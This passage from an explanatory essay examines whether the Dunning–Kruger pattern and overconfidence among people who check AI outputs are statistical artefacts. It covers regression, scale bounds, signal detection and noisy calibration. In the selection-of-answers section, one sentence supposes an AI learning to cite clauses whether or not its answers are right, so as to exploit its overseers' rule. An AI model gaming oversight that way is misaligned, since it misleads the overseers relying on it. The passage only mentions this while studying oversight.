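where ε is normal noise with an average of zero. The student writes down y* if it lies between 0 and 100, and otherwise the nearest limit. This is a censored model, or Tobit model, which treats an answer at the limit as standing for an unseen value beyond it. No student actually predicts 0 or 100, so a second version replaces the limits with random points near them. The model produces weak students who overestimate themselves and strong ones who underestimate themselves, with no metacognitive deficit. Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the pattern is a statistical artefact.

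Their own estimates make this hard to accept as a full explanation. The noise that best accounts for the individual predictions has a standard deviation of 12.7 points, close to the 13.0-point spread of the gaps between predictions and marks. With that much noise, the model matches the observed curve at low marks but not at high ones. The near-perfect fit needs a standard deviation of 29.6, more than twice the spread in the data. With a standard deviation of 12.7, a student who scored 60 is about three standard deviations below the ceiling. Only 14% of the students scored above 60, so the ceiling can have had little effect on the rest.

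The model also assumes that intended predictions rise point for point with marks, so any flattening has to come from the bounds. Students whose predictions rose only half as fast as their marks would produce a similar curve even without the bounds. The website Clearer Thinking reports that a test's floor and ceiling, combined with noisy self-estimates, can create a false Dunning–Kruger effect, but only a small one.

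### Models for bounded answers

Researchers still need to account for the scales' bounds when they compare overseers, but every available model relies on an assumption that may not hold.

A censored model assumes that people who answer at the limit of the scale would have gone further if they could, and that the noise is normally distributed and equally large for everyone. The first assumption is plausible for a rating scale that ends at "highly confident". It is less plausible for stated probabilities, because an overseer who answers 100% may mean exactly that, and no higher probability exists. A study of people who answered law-school admission questions with AI, covered in a later section, uses a censored model.

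Binomial models treat the accuracy score, the number of right verdicts out of n, as the result of n independent draws with the same hit rate p. The variance of the proportion right is then p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Using such a model guards against reading too much into a perfect score. An overseer with a hit rate of 86% still gets 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so someone who scores 20 out of 20 and states 93% confidence has not shown any underconfidence. The independence assumption fails if one misunderstanding affects many verdicts. For example, an overseer who misunderstands penalty clauses will get all the verdicts about them wrong, and scores will then vary more than the model allows.

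Ordered beta regression is a newer option for confidence sliders. The ordinary beta distribution handles values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves, which are common answers. Many researchers get round this by nudging the extreme answers inwards, by an amount that depends on the sample size, so that 100% becomes 99.5% in a sample of 100 and 99.95% in a sample of 1,000. Kubinec (2022), in *Ordered Beta Regression*, found in simulations that this can change the results unpredictably. His model assumes a single underlying scale with two cut points, k₁ and k₂. If η is a person's predicted position on that scale and g is the logistic function, then

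P(answer is 0) = 1 − g(η − k₁)

P(answer is 1) = g(η − k₂)

and the remaining answers follow a beta distribution. (A scale from 50% to 100% has to be stretched to run from 0 to 1 first.) The key assumption is that an overseer who answers 100% differs from one who answers 95% only in degree. If some overseers type 100% out of habit, a model with separate equations for the extreme answers fits better, but it needs about three times as many coefficients and can overfit.

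None of these models can recover information that the test did not collect. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy for its takers. By the time a quarter of them had perfect scores, the rank correlation measuring how well the test ordered the top fifth had fallen from about 0.54 to 0.28. A model with a bounded ability scale did no better than a standard unbounded one, because no model can distinguish between people who gave identical answers.

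### Hard tasks change which group looks wrong

Difficulty distorts comparisons even when nobody is near the end of the scale. In *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) asked people how they ranked against others on 12 tasks across three studies. On easy tasks, the worst performers tended to misjudge their rank the most, as in the Cornell result. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers judged their rank about equally well, and on harder ones the best performers misjudged it more than the worst.

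They explain this with noise that is similar at every skill level, plus a bias that depends on how hard the task feels. In the earlier example of regression and the better-than-average effect, raising everyone's estimate by 19 percentile points left the bottom quarter 50 points too high and the top quarter 12 too low. If a hard task makes everyone feel worse than average and lowers their estimates by 19 points instead, the errors become +12 and −50, so the skilled look like the unaware group. Weak performers may still have a metacognitive deficit, but the size of their errors about rank can't establish it.

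In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy suggest this happens because people have imperfect information about themselves and even worse information about others.

In their model, a score is the sum of how easy the task is for everyone, with variance v_S, and a personal component, with variance v_L. After the task, a person has an unbiased impression y of their own score, with error variance v_E. If m is the score they expected beforehand, the best estimates are

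own score = m + (y − m)(v_S + v_L)/(v_S + v_L + v_E)

others' average score = m + (y − m)v_S/(v_S + v_L + v_E)

Suppose overseers expect to get 70% right, but a batch of AI outputs is so hard that they all get 50%. With v_S and v_L at 100 and v_E at 50, an overseer whose impression of their own score is 50% will estimate 54% for themselves and 62% for the others. They overestimate their score by 4 points and believe they are 8 points below average, even though they are using their information correctly. If the batch is easy and everyone gets 90%, an overseer with an accurate impression will, by the same correct reasoning, estimate 86% for themselves and 78% for the others. They then underestimate their score by 4 points and believe they are 8 points above average.

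### The hard–easy effect

The hard–easy effect is the tendency for people to be more overconfident on harder sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. In two-choice experiments, the switch usually comes when people are right about 75% of the time. Some psychologists took the effect as evidence of a bias in how people weigh what they know. Juslin and colleagues reply that much of it comes from the ends of the scale, from regression, and from using the same proportion of correct answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, as described earlier.

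They tested this on 17 data sets from their own laboratory. To avoid measuring difficulty and overconfidence on the same questions, they split each set's questions into two parts, measured difficulty on one and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the parts. They used their model of noisy reporting to correct for the effects of the ends of the scale.

| Correction | Slope of overconfidence on proportion right |
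|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| Double use of the proportion right | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

Without correction, a set on which people did 10 points worse showed about 6 points more overconfidence. With both corrections, the difference falls to 2 points and the slope no longer differs reliably from zero. But the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so the data are also compatible with a sizeable effect. Juslin and colleagues urge caution because errors in the two corrections could add up.

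*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) shows that well-calibrated people produce the hard-easy effect on almost any realistic test, as do people whose confidence is random. The effect appears whenever overconfidence and the proportion right have a negative covariance. Overconfidence is confidence minus the proportion right, and this subtraction pushes the covariance down, just as it does with individual accuracy scores. Merkle modelled people whose inner confidence is perfectly calibrated on every question but who report it with some noise. For them, the covariance is negative if the variance of the noise is below the average of t(1 − t), where t is the chance of being right on a question. If t is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, that average is 0.167, while estimates of the noise variance range from 0.015 to 0.03. The proof covers only the direction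 of the effect, so a very large effect on long tests could still show that people fail to notice difficulty.

The same pattern appears in AI models' confidence in their own answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, and overconfidence was greater on harder questions. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests whether a single model is more overconfident in the domains where it performs worse, and calls this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. This is the hard–easy effect, which can occur even if weaker models are no worse than stronger ones at detecting their own errors.

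### Choosing the outputs that overseers check

The questions in a study can be unrepresentative as well as hard. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of general-knowledge questions that researchers had selected in various ways with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% for both, but people were right 64% of the time on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty explained only part of the gap. Among sets on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

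Selected question sets may contain too many trick questions, on which a usually sound clue points to the wrong answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists entirely of questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer. In *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, 169 people took a seven-question version and on average got 1.8 right but thought they had got 4.9 right. Even the 12 people in the top group overestimated their scores, getting 4.3 right on average but estimating 5.3.

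A similar choice could determine the result of an oversight study. Suppose a group of overseers accept an AI's legal answer if it cites the relevant clause and reject it otherwise. This rule gives the right verdict 85% of the time in their daily work, and they state 80% confidence in every verdict. A researcher then tests them on three sets of 100 answers.

| Set of answers | Clue works | Clue misleads | Proportion right | Confidence | Difference |
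|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of daily work | 85 | 15 | 85% | 80% | −5 points |
| Answers chosen to be hard | 70 | 30 | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Answers chosen to mislead | 50 | 50 | 50% | 80% | +30 |

The overseers use the same rule and state the same confidence throughout, but they go from underconfident to badly overconfident. The 30 points would be a danger if the AI learned to cite clauses whether or not its answers were right, but they are weak evidence of how well calibrated the overseers are in their current work.

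The 50% floor makes very misleading sets even harder to interpret. If overseers are right on only 40% of a set, even one who reports 50% confidence in every verdict will look 10 points overconfident. Asking instead for the probability that the AI's answer is correct, from 0% to 100%, removes the floor, but noise can still look like overconfidence when these probabilities are converted to verdicts. An overseer who has no idea might write 40% half the time and 60% the other half. These answers average 50%, as they should, but they become rejections and acceptances with 60% confidence each. Since only half of those verdicts will be right on average, the overseer will look 10 points overconfident.

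When an AI's outputs are nearly always right, an overseer who misses every error can still look well calibrated. If 98% of the answers are correct, an overseer who accepts everything with 95% confidence looks only 3 points underconfident. About two-thirds of such overseers will see no wrong answers in a batch of 20, so their verdicts will be identical to those of a careful reader who would have caught any error. A researcher can add wrong answers to the batch to tell them apart. But if 30% of the answers are now wrong, the overseer who accepts everything looks 25 points overconfident, and that figure depends on how many errors the researcher added.

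## Which tests can show that weak judges really know less about their own errors?

Luck, regression to the mean and the limits of the scale can make weak judges look the most overconfident, so a quartile plot can't show whether they have a metacognitive deficit. Researchers have looked for results that a deficit would produce but these artefacts wouldn't. Most of their studies are about how people rate their own intelligence or test scores, but the same methods work for overseers and their verdicts.

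### Scatter and curvature

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that don't sort people into quarters. Both start from the straight line that best predicts self-estimates from measured ability:

self-estimate = a + b × ability + residual

The residual is the distance between a person's self-estimate and the line. Regression to the mean makes the line shallow, and the better-than-average effect raises it. Neither bends the line or makes the residuals larger at one end than at the other.

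Gignac and Zajenkowski argue that if less able people know less about their own ability, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the regression line. The Glejser test checks for this by correlating the absolute size of the residuals with ability, and the correlation should be negative if less able people do know less. The other test adds c × ability² to the regression equation. In that case c should be positive, because self-estimates should follow ability closely among able people and only loosely among weak ones, so the line gets steeper as ability rises.

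They applied both tests to 929 members of the public, who rated their own intelligence and took a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. The Glejser correlation was −0.05, which was not statistically significant, and the line relating self-estimates to test scores was almost perfectly straight. *Assessing Potential Heteroscedasticity in Psychological Data* (Correa, Kneib and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzes the same data and reports a slope of 0.34, so people whose IQs differed by 30 points differed by only about 10 points, on average, in their self-estimates.

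A correlation of −0.05 would mean a very small deficit even if it were real. The residuals in these data have a standard deviation of 13.6 IQ points. If they are normally distributed and their spread changes steadily with ability, the standard deviation would be about 14.1 points for people one standard deviation below average ability and 13.1 for people one above.

Correa and colleagues got different results on scatter from different tests. Two versions of the Breusch–Pagan test, which uses squared residuals, rejected equal scatter (p ≈ 0.03), but the Glejser test and a broader check of the model's assumptions did not. The two versions are too similar to count as much separate evidence, and neither shows which end of the scale has more scatter. The data also combine three samples whose residuals form visible clusters, so differences between the samples may explain some of the uneven scatter.

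The Glejser test has a deeper problem, because people with poor information don't necessarily give scattered estimates. Suppose overseers' true hit rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Strong overseers' impressions of their own hit rates are typically off by 5 points, and weak overseers' impressions by 20. If they all combine their impression with the 70% average in the way that minimizes error, the strong overseers give their impression a weight of 0.8 and the weak ones a weight of 0.2. The scatter in their estimates is then 0.8 × 5 = 4 points for the strong and 0.2 × 20 = 4 points for the weak. The Glejser test would find no difference, although the weak overseers know far less about their own hit rates. The curvature test could detect the difference, since estimates rise by 0.8 points per point of true hit rate among the strong and by 0.2 among the weak. *Comment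 on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) points out that Gignac himself has since questioned whether the Glejser test is valid for this purpose.

### Twenty-five boxes on an IQ scale

Hiller's own objection is to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings to IQs. Participants marked one of 25 boxes running from very low to very high intelligence, and the boxes were scored as IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of 5. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people reach. Hiller thinks somebody who marks box 20 more likely means they are brighter than about four-fifths of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. He suggests treating the boxes as percentiles and converting them with the normal curve.

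Stretching the boxes evenly over too wide a range can't have changed the results, because both tests give the same result under any linear rescaling. Unequal steps between boxes could change them. On Hiller's scale, one box covers 1.5 IQ points in the middle and 7.5 at either end. People in this sample placed themselves above the middle on average, so his conversion would spread the self-estimates of the most able further apart. That would make the line steeper at the top, as expected from a deficit, but it would also increase the scatter there, which is evidence against one.

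*Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), a reply to Hiller, reports that the data still gave no evidence of a deficit with his conversion applied. It also cites one earlier study that had asked for percentiles directly, whose data largely failed to support a deficit under the curvature test.

In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) avoided the conversion by asking 281 people, mostly students, to place themselves on a graph of the IQ distribution. Sorting them into quarters produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. But the Glejser correlation was significant only for verbal intelligence, at −0.17. The curvature test gave fragile evidence of an effect for verbal and numerical intelligence, and the numerical effect disappeared when the researchers left out one participant.

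Studies with other self-ratings have kept the question open. In 2023, Dunkel and colleagues repeated the original analysis using two questions about how intelligent people thought they were, with answers such as "slightly above average". Hiller objects that these answers aren't evenly spaced either. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) then applied the models from both papers to a nationally representative British cohort and did find the effect. Its measure of ability combines 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16, so luck affects it much less than it would a single test. However, participants rated their school performance and how clever they were, not their scores on those 18 tests.

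### A second measure of skill

Another approach, split-half grouping, deals directly with the luck in the test score. The false pattern comes from using one score twice, so a researcher can measure skill on one batch of outputs and overconfidence on another. In the earlier example of overseers with identical skill, this removes the pattern.

But luck in the score used to group overseers now hides real differences between them. Suppose true hit rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Stated confidence averages 75% and rises by half a point for each point of skill, so the true slope of overconfidence on skill is −0.5. Each overseer judges two batches of 20 outputs, so luck accounts for half of the variance in each batch's score. The table groups the overseers in two ways and shows each group's overconfidence on batch 1.

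| Score used for grouping | Grouped by batch 1: overconfidence | Grouped by batch 2: average batch 1 score | Grouped by batch 2: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +20 points | 60% | +10 points |
| 70% | +5 | 70% | +5 |
| 90% | −10 | 80% | 0 |

When judges are grouped by their batch 1 scores, overconfidence falls by 30 points as the score rises by 40, a slope of −0.75. When they are grouped by their batch 2 scores, it falls by only 10 points over the same range, a slope of −0.25. Splitting the data removes the exaggeration but makes the effect look too small.

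The third column contains the remedy. Overseers who differ by 40 points on batch 2 differ by only 20 points on batch 1, because half of the original gap was luck. Dividing the 10-point fall in overconfidence by these 20 points gives −0.5, the true slope. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. One first predicts each overseer's batch 1 score from their batch 2 score, and then relates overconfidence on batch 1 to the predicted scores. With C for confidence and A₁ and A₂ for the two scores,

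slope = Cov(C − A₁, A₂) / Cov(A₁, A₂) = b − 1

where b is again how much confidence rises for each point of real skill. Feld and colleagues show that this also works when people state their confidence after the test and can sense some of their luck.

They suggest that the missing correction may explain why Krueger and Mueller, who used a second test without it, found no Dunning–Kruger effect in 2002. Without the correction, a true slope of −0.5 would shrink to about −0.09 at the correlation of 0.17 mentioned earlier for their difficult test.

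The method depends on luck in the second score being unrelated to skill, to overconfidence and to luck in the first score. If an overseer is tired for both batches, or if both contain the same misleading clue, the shared bad luck brings back part of the artefact. Randomly splitting one session's outputs into halves therefore doesn't remove all of it.

Feld and colleagues tried the method on 67 economics students in Maastricht, who predicted their exam grade four weeks in advance. Grades ran from 0 to 10, and students whose prediction was within a quarter of a point had a chance of winning a voucher. They expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45. The ordinary slope of overestimation on the exam grade was −0.77. The slope was −0.60 (95% confidence interval about −0.75 to −0.45) when the students' average grade from the previous year was used as the second measure. On the fitted line, a student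 near the bottom of the class (the 10th percentile of skill) overestimates their grade by about 1.8 points, and a student near the top (the 90th) underestimates it by 0.2. The paper gives 1.41 instead of 1.8, but that doesn't follow from its coefficients.

The true slope may be steeper than estimated. Students knew their earlier grades, and those who had been lucky may have become more confident, which would make the effect look smaller. Feld and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound.

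This study shows that luck in the exam can't account for all of the pattern, and Dunning cites it as proof that the effect survives when researchers avoid using one score twice. But a slope of −0.60 means that b is about 0.4, and removing the luck from the test doesn't show whether b is that low because weak performers have a deficit or because self-knowledge is equally vague at every level.

### A model of how people estimate their scores

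Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, tried to separate the two by modelling how a person arrives at an estimate. In their model, people start with a belief about their ability, look back at each answer, judge whether it was right, and update their belief by Bayes' rule. On a question with five options, the chance of answering correctly is

p = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

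where θ is the person's ability as they see it, β is the difficulty of the question and 0.2 is the chance of a lucky guess. People can be wrong about whether they got a question right. If this happens with probability ε, then

P(believes the answer was right) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A larger ε makes the answers less informative, so everyone's estimate stays closer to their starting belief. If that belief is optimistic and ε is the same for everyone, weak performers overestimate themselves a lot and strong ones underestimate themselves a little. This version of the model produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern without any deficit specific to weak performers.

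The rival version lets ε fall as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (proportion right)

Weak performers then misjudge more of their answers, and the curve of estimated against actual scores becomes flatter at the low end. The two versions differ mainly at extreme scores, which few people get, and look almost the same in a quartile plot. Jansen and colleagues therefore repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logical reasoning studies online with about 3,500 people in each. The table includes each version's typical error, the square root of its average squared error in predicting people's estimates.

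| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best-fitting ε, same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting ε, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Typical error with the same ε for everyone | 3.76 questions | 3.97 questions |
| Typical error with ε depending on score | 3.74 questions | 3.94 questions |

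The version with a deficit had an advantage of 29 points on the grammar test and 49 on the logical reasoning test, measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually consider 10 points strong evidence. But this version reduced the typical error by less than 1%. With thousands of participants, even a slight bend in the curve can produce strong statistical evidence.

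It is less certain that the bend reflects error detection. Taken literally, the fitted model implies that even someone with a perfect score misjudges 35% of their answers, so ε probably also reflects other reasons for vague estimates. Jansen and colleagues note that changing how firmly people hold their starting belief has similar effects, and they interpret their conclusion as applying to a general ability to learn from one's performance. They also used the test score as the measure of skill, so luck could still have affected the shape of the curve.

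Such luck would have mattered most among the lowest scorers. On a test with 20 five-option questions, someone who guesses every answer gets 4 right on average, and only chance separates guessers who score 2 from those who score 5. Their self-estimates can't follow that difference, so the curve flattens at the bottom however well people know their own ability. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, examined two samples that match those of Jansen and colleagues in size and subject. He compared a straight line with a flexible curve that follows the local average of the data. The lowest scorers' self-estimates rose above the line by at most 7 to 9 percentile points. Only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, showed this rise, and all of them had scored no better than chance. He also found that the tests' reliability fell to about 0.40 at extreme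 scores.

Gignac concludes that the effect is negligible. However, his figures measure only how much more the weakest people overestimate themselves than a straight line predicts, and the line already includes most of the overestimation in a quartile plot. Only the excess could count as evidence that weak judges know less about their own errors, but a firm that relies on its reviewers' self-estimates would have to deal with all of the overestimation.

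### Confidence in single answers

Researchers can use confidence ratings for single answers to check directly whether weak judges are worse at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones. But weak judges would be worse at this even if they had no metacognitive deficit.

Signal detection theory explains why. It represents the evidence an overseer gets from each output as a number. Noise spreads these numbers around a higher average for correct outputs and a lower one for wrong outputs, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The overseer accepts an output if its number is above the midpoint between the averages, and should be more confident the further the number is from that midpoint. Weak overseers have a small d′, so even their strongest evidence is often misleading. The table shows the best AUC that an overseer could achieve if correct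 and wrong outputs are equally common and all outputs are equally hard.

| Verdicts right | d′ | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 85% | 2.07 | 0.81 |

All three overseers use their evidence perfectly, yet the weakest one's confidence is a much poorer guide to their errors.

Meta-d′ allows for this. It is the d′ that a person with perfect access to their evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the overseer's actual d′ gives the overseer's metacognitive efficiency. If an overseer is right 85% of the time but has an AUC of 0.67, their meta-d′ is about 1.05 and their efficiency about 0.5. An overseer who is right 60% of the time with an AUC of 0.58 has an efficiency of 1. The first overseer's confidence still separates correct judgments from errors better, but it uses only about half of the available information.

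*Skill and self-knowledge* used these measures on 151 university students and graduates. They solved 48 two-choice pattern puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90 for which they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Weak performers had a lower meta-d′, as a difference in skill alone would produce. Their efficiency was no lower than strong performers', and they were less confident on average. Differences in people's scores accounted for nearly all of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and the metacognitive measures did not explain it.

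This is the most direct evidence against a deficit in the strong sense, that weak performers make worse use of what they know. A modest deficit is still possible, because *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that efficiency has quite poor test–retest reliability with the usual number of trials, and an unreliable measure will correlate weakly with skill even if the true link is strong. Another known flaw in the measure can't explain the result. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that people who tend towards high confidence get higher efficiency scores. The weak performers tended towards low confidence, so this flaw would have made them appear to have a deficit even if they had none.

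Measuring efficiency is harder when outputs vary in difficulty, as AI outputs normally do. Ada, the contract reviewer from the first section, was right 70% of the time and had an AUC of 0.74, which is above the limit in the table. Her AUC was that high because half of her verdicts were on easy answers and half on hard ones, and she could tell which were which. A meta-d′ analysis would put her efficiency above 1. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoided this problem by using puzzles of similar difficulty.

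McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, looked at average confidence instead of efficiency because their questions didn't meet the assumptions for calculating efficiency. Among 537 people in the UK who answered questions about biology and probability, those who knew less were less confident in their answers. The paper also describes an earlier study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, yet both rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. On the individual questions, however, the weakest were considerably less certain than the strongest, which shows some awareness of their ignorance.

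People can be less confident than others and still be more overconfident. An overseer who is right 60% of the time and states 80% confidence is less confident than one who is right 90% of the time and states 90%, but is overconfident by 20 points while the other is perfectly calibrated. McIntosh and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from lower confidence that the least knowledgeable people didn't really overestimate their knowledge. Four-point ratings can't show whether these people did, because the ratings aren't probabilities.

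Dunning's evidence includes judgments about a single performance. Of 95 medical students who took a test in resuscitation, 36 failed, and only 3 of those realised it before they saw a video of themselves. Interpreting this result also requires knowing how many of the 59 who passed thought they had failed. If hardly any did, nearly all the students assumed they had passed, and those who failed had no less insight than the rest.

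### How much of the pattern survives

Low scorers overestimate themselves by more than luck can explain. In the study by Feld and colleagues, which covered one small class, about four-fifths of the raw slope remained after correcting for luck. Most of what remains can be explained by self-estimates that track skill only loosely at every level, without any special deficit among low scorers. Evidence for such a deficit comes mainly from the studies by Jansen and colleagues and by Adamecz and colleagues. In the Jansen study, accounting for it barely improves predictions of people's self-estimates.

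Weak judges know less about their own errors in the sense that their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Whatever the cause, a firm that uses confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck will catch fewer of a weak overseer's mistakes. But this poorer separation results from weak evidence and doesn't imply that weak overseers state probabilities that are too high.

Many of the negative results come from studies too small to detect a modest deficit. Detecting a Glejser correlation of −0.10 four times out of five takes about 780 people, and detecting one of −0.05 takes about 3,100. Gignac and Zajenkowski's sample would usually have revealed a correlation of −0.10 but had only about a one-in-three chance of revealing one of −0.05. With 50 overseers, the chance of detecting −0.10 is about one in ten. The comparison of models by Jansen and colleagues needs similarly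 large samples. In their simulations, data from even 4,000 participants favoured the model with a deficit only 82% to 85% of the time, assuming a deficit as large as in their pilot studies.

*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, of 425 and 317 people, in which participants gave absolute and relative assessments of their own creativity before and after the task. The Glejser correlation was negative in all eight cases but significant in only four, and only the relative assessments made after the task gave a significant result in both studies. The title is fair, but a weak effect would also be expected to produce this many small correlations in the same direction in samples of this size.

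The choice of scale can create or remove curvature even in a large sample. Suppose three groups of overseers have hit rates of 60%, 75% and 90% and state average confidence of 70%, 77.5% and 85%. In percentages, these points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, so the curvature test finds no deficit. If a researcher converts both measures to log-odds, a common way of handling probabilities, the slope is 0.56 between the weaker two groups and 0.45 between the stronger two. From the same answers, the strongest overseers' confidence now appears to track their accuracy least closely.

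## How does noise distort calibration curves and confidence in wrong answers?

Random error also distorts a single overseer's calibration curve, which plots how often answers are correct at each stated probability. A perfectly calibrated overseer's points lie on the diagonal. Noise in the stated probabilities flattens the curve even when the beliefs behind them are exactly right. Answers rated 90% likely to be correct are then right less often than that, and answers rated 10% likely are right more often, a pattern researchers usually call overconfidence.

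### Sound beliefs, noisy reports

Suppose an overseer estimates the chance that each of 800 AI answers is correct. The true chance is 60% for half of the answers and 80% for the other half, and the overseer knows which are which. The overseer writes down the figure they believe half of the time, a figure 20 points too high a quarter of the time, and a figure 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

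| Stated probability | Answers the overseer believed 60% likely | Answers the overseer believed 80% likely | Correct answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 0 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 200 of 300 | 67% |
| 80% | 100 | 200 | 220 of 300 | 73% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% |

The overseer's reports average 70% and 70% of the answers are correct, so the overseer isn't overconfident on average. But a fifth of the answers they rate at 100% are wrong, because each of those reports is an 80% belief plus an upward error. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

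If V_T is the variance of the beliefs and V_E the variance of the noise, the best straight line through the curve has

slope = V_T / (V_T + V_E)

The reliability of the reports here is 100/(100 + 200), or one third, so a 20-point rise in stated probability corresponds to a rise of less than 7 points in the hit rate.

On a confidence scale that starts at 50%, noise means that answers people call guesses are right more than half the time, and answers they call certain are sometimes wrong. The noisy-reporting model from Juslin and colleagues, described earlier, produces a calibration curve that is typically within 3 percentage points of the one in their data.

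### Overconfident and underconfident at once

For decades, two groups of psychologists reached opposite conclusions about the probabilities people state. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions given new evidence grouped judgments by the real probability of each event, which they knew, and generally found that people's estimates were too cautious. Researchers studying calibration grouped judgments by stated probability and generally found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* and showed that the same data can produce both results. They then reproduced both with a model that adds only random error to people's true judgments.

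Noise from misclassifying answers can look like overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how the answers are grouped. Suppose 200 answers are each 80% likely to be correct and another 200 are each 20% likely, and an overseer mistakes one kind for the other a quarter of the time. The overseer then gives 80% confidence to 150 answers of the first kind and 50 of the second. Of these 200 answers, 130 are correct, a hit rate of 65%, which looks like overconfidence. But the 200 answers that really were 80% likely to be correct received 80% confidence 150 times and 20% confidence 50 times. Their average confidence is 65%, which looks like underconfidence.

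The earlier overseer would not look underconfident under this second grouping, because their reports averaged out to what they believed. Noise produces both results when it also pulls the average report towards the middle, as happens with mix-ups and at the ends of the scale.

Grouping by stated probability is more useful for oversight, because a firm deciding whether to recheck an answer can see the overseer's stated 80% but not the answer's real chance of being correct. *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments* (Budescu and Johnson, 2011) treats the two groupings as distinct types of calibration, so a result from one can't be compared directly with a result from the other.

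### Is noise a kind of overconfidence?

Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence as random error use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. A firm may not care about the difference, since it loses money when answers marked 100% are wrong, whether the cause is noise or misplaced certainty. But the remedies differ, because telling an overseer to be humbler won't help if their beliefs are already right.

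Whether noise reflects a fault in an overseer's judgment depends on where it enters. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe random errors both when people form an opinion and when they turn it into a number. An overseer who sometimes misreads contracts could allow for that by moving every estimate towards the base rate, and failing to do so is a fault of judgment. An overseer who believes 80% but carelessly drags a slider to 100% has only a reporting problem.

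Researchers can measure the noise by asking overseers to report their confidence in the same answers twice. If the errors are independent and centred on the belief, the correlation between the two sets of reports equals V_T/(V_T + V_E), which is also the slope that noise alone would give the calibration curve. If the observed slope is clearly lower, the beliefs themselves are too extreme. However, if overseers remember their first reports, the correlation will be too high, and researchers could mistake noise for extreme beliefs.

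Averaging repeated reports also reduces noise. With two reports per answer, the slope in the first example rises from a third to a half. Averaging across people combines their different information as well. Ariely and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which average estimates became steadily better at separating true statements from false ones as the number of people rose from 1 to 21. In theory, if enough people judge independently, nearly every statement with an average above 50% is true, so an average of 70% is far too low. A study that averages overseers' confidence before plotting it could therefore hide overconfidence in every one of them.

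Noise probably doesn't explain all overconfidence. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for comparing real data with what a perfectly calibrated but noisy judge would produce. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond what noise alone would produce.

The blood-cell image experiment described in the first section shows how comparing groups can help determine whether noise explains a change in calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* fitted a calibration curve in log-odds, on which a slope of 1 is ideal. Among participants who saw the cautious AI, the slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. By that curve, when they reported 90% confidence, their chance of being right was about 68% at first and 77% later. Noisy reports could explain part of the low starting slope, but they are less likely to explain the improvement, because the slope hardly changed in the other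 two groups, who did the same task and had no obvious reason to stay noisier.

### Confidence when the AI was wrong

Studies of people working with AI often report how confident participants were when the AI was wrong. These are the dangerous cases, but the figure can make a perfectly calibrated overseer look poorly calibrated. Suppose such an overseer accepts 200 answers, giving 100 of them a 90% chance of being correct and the other 100 a 60% chance.

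| Stated probability | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |

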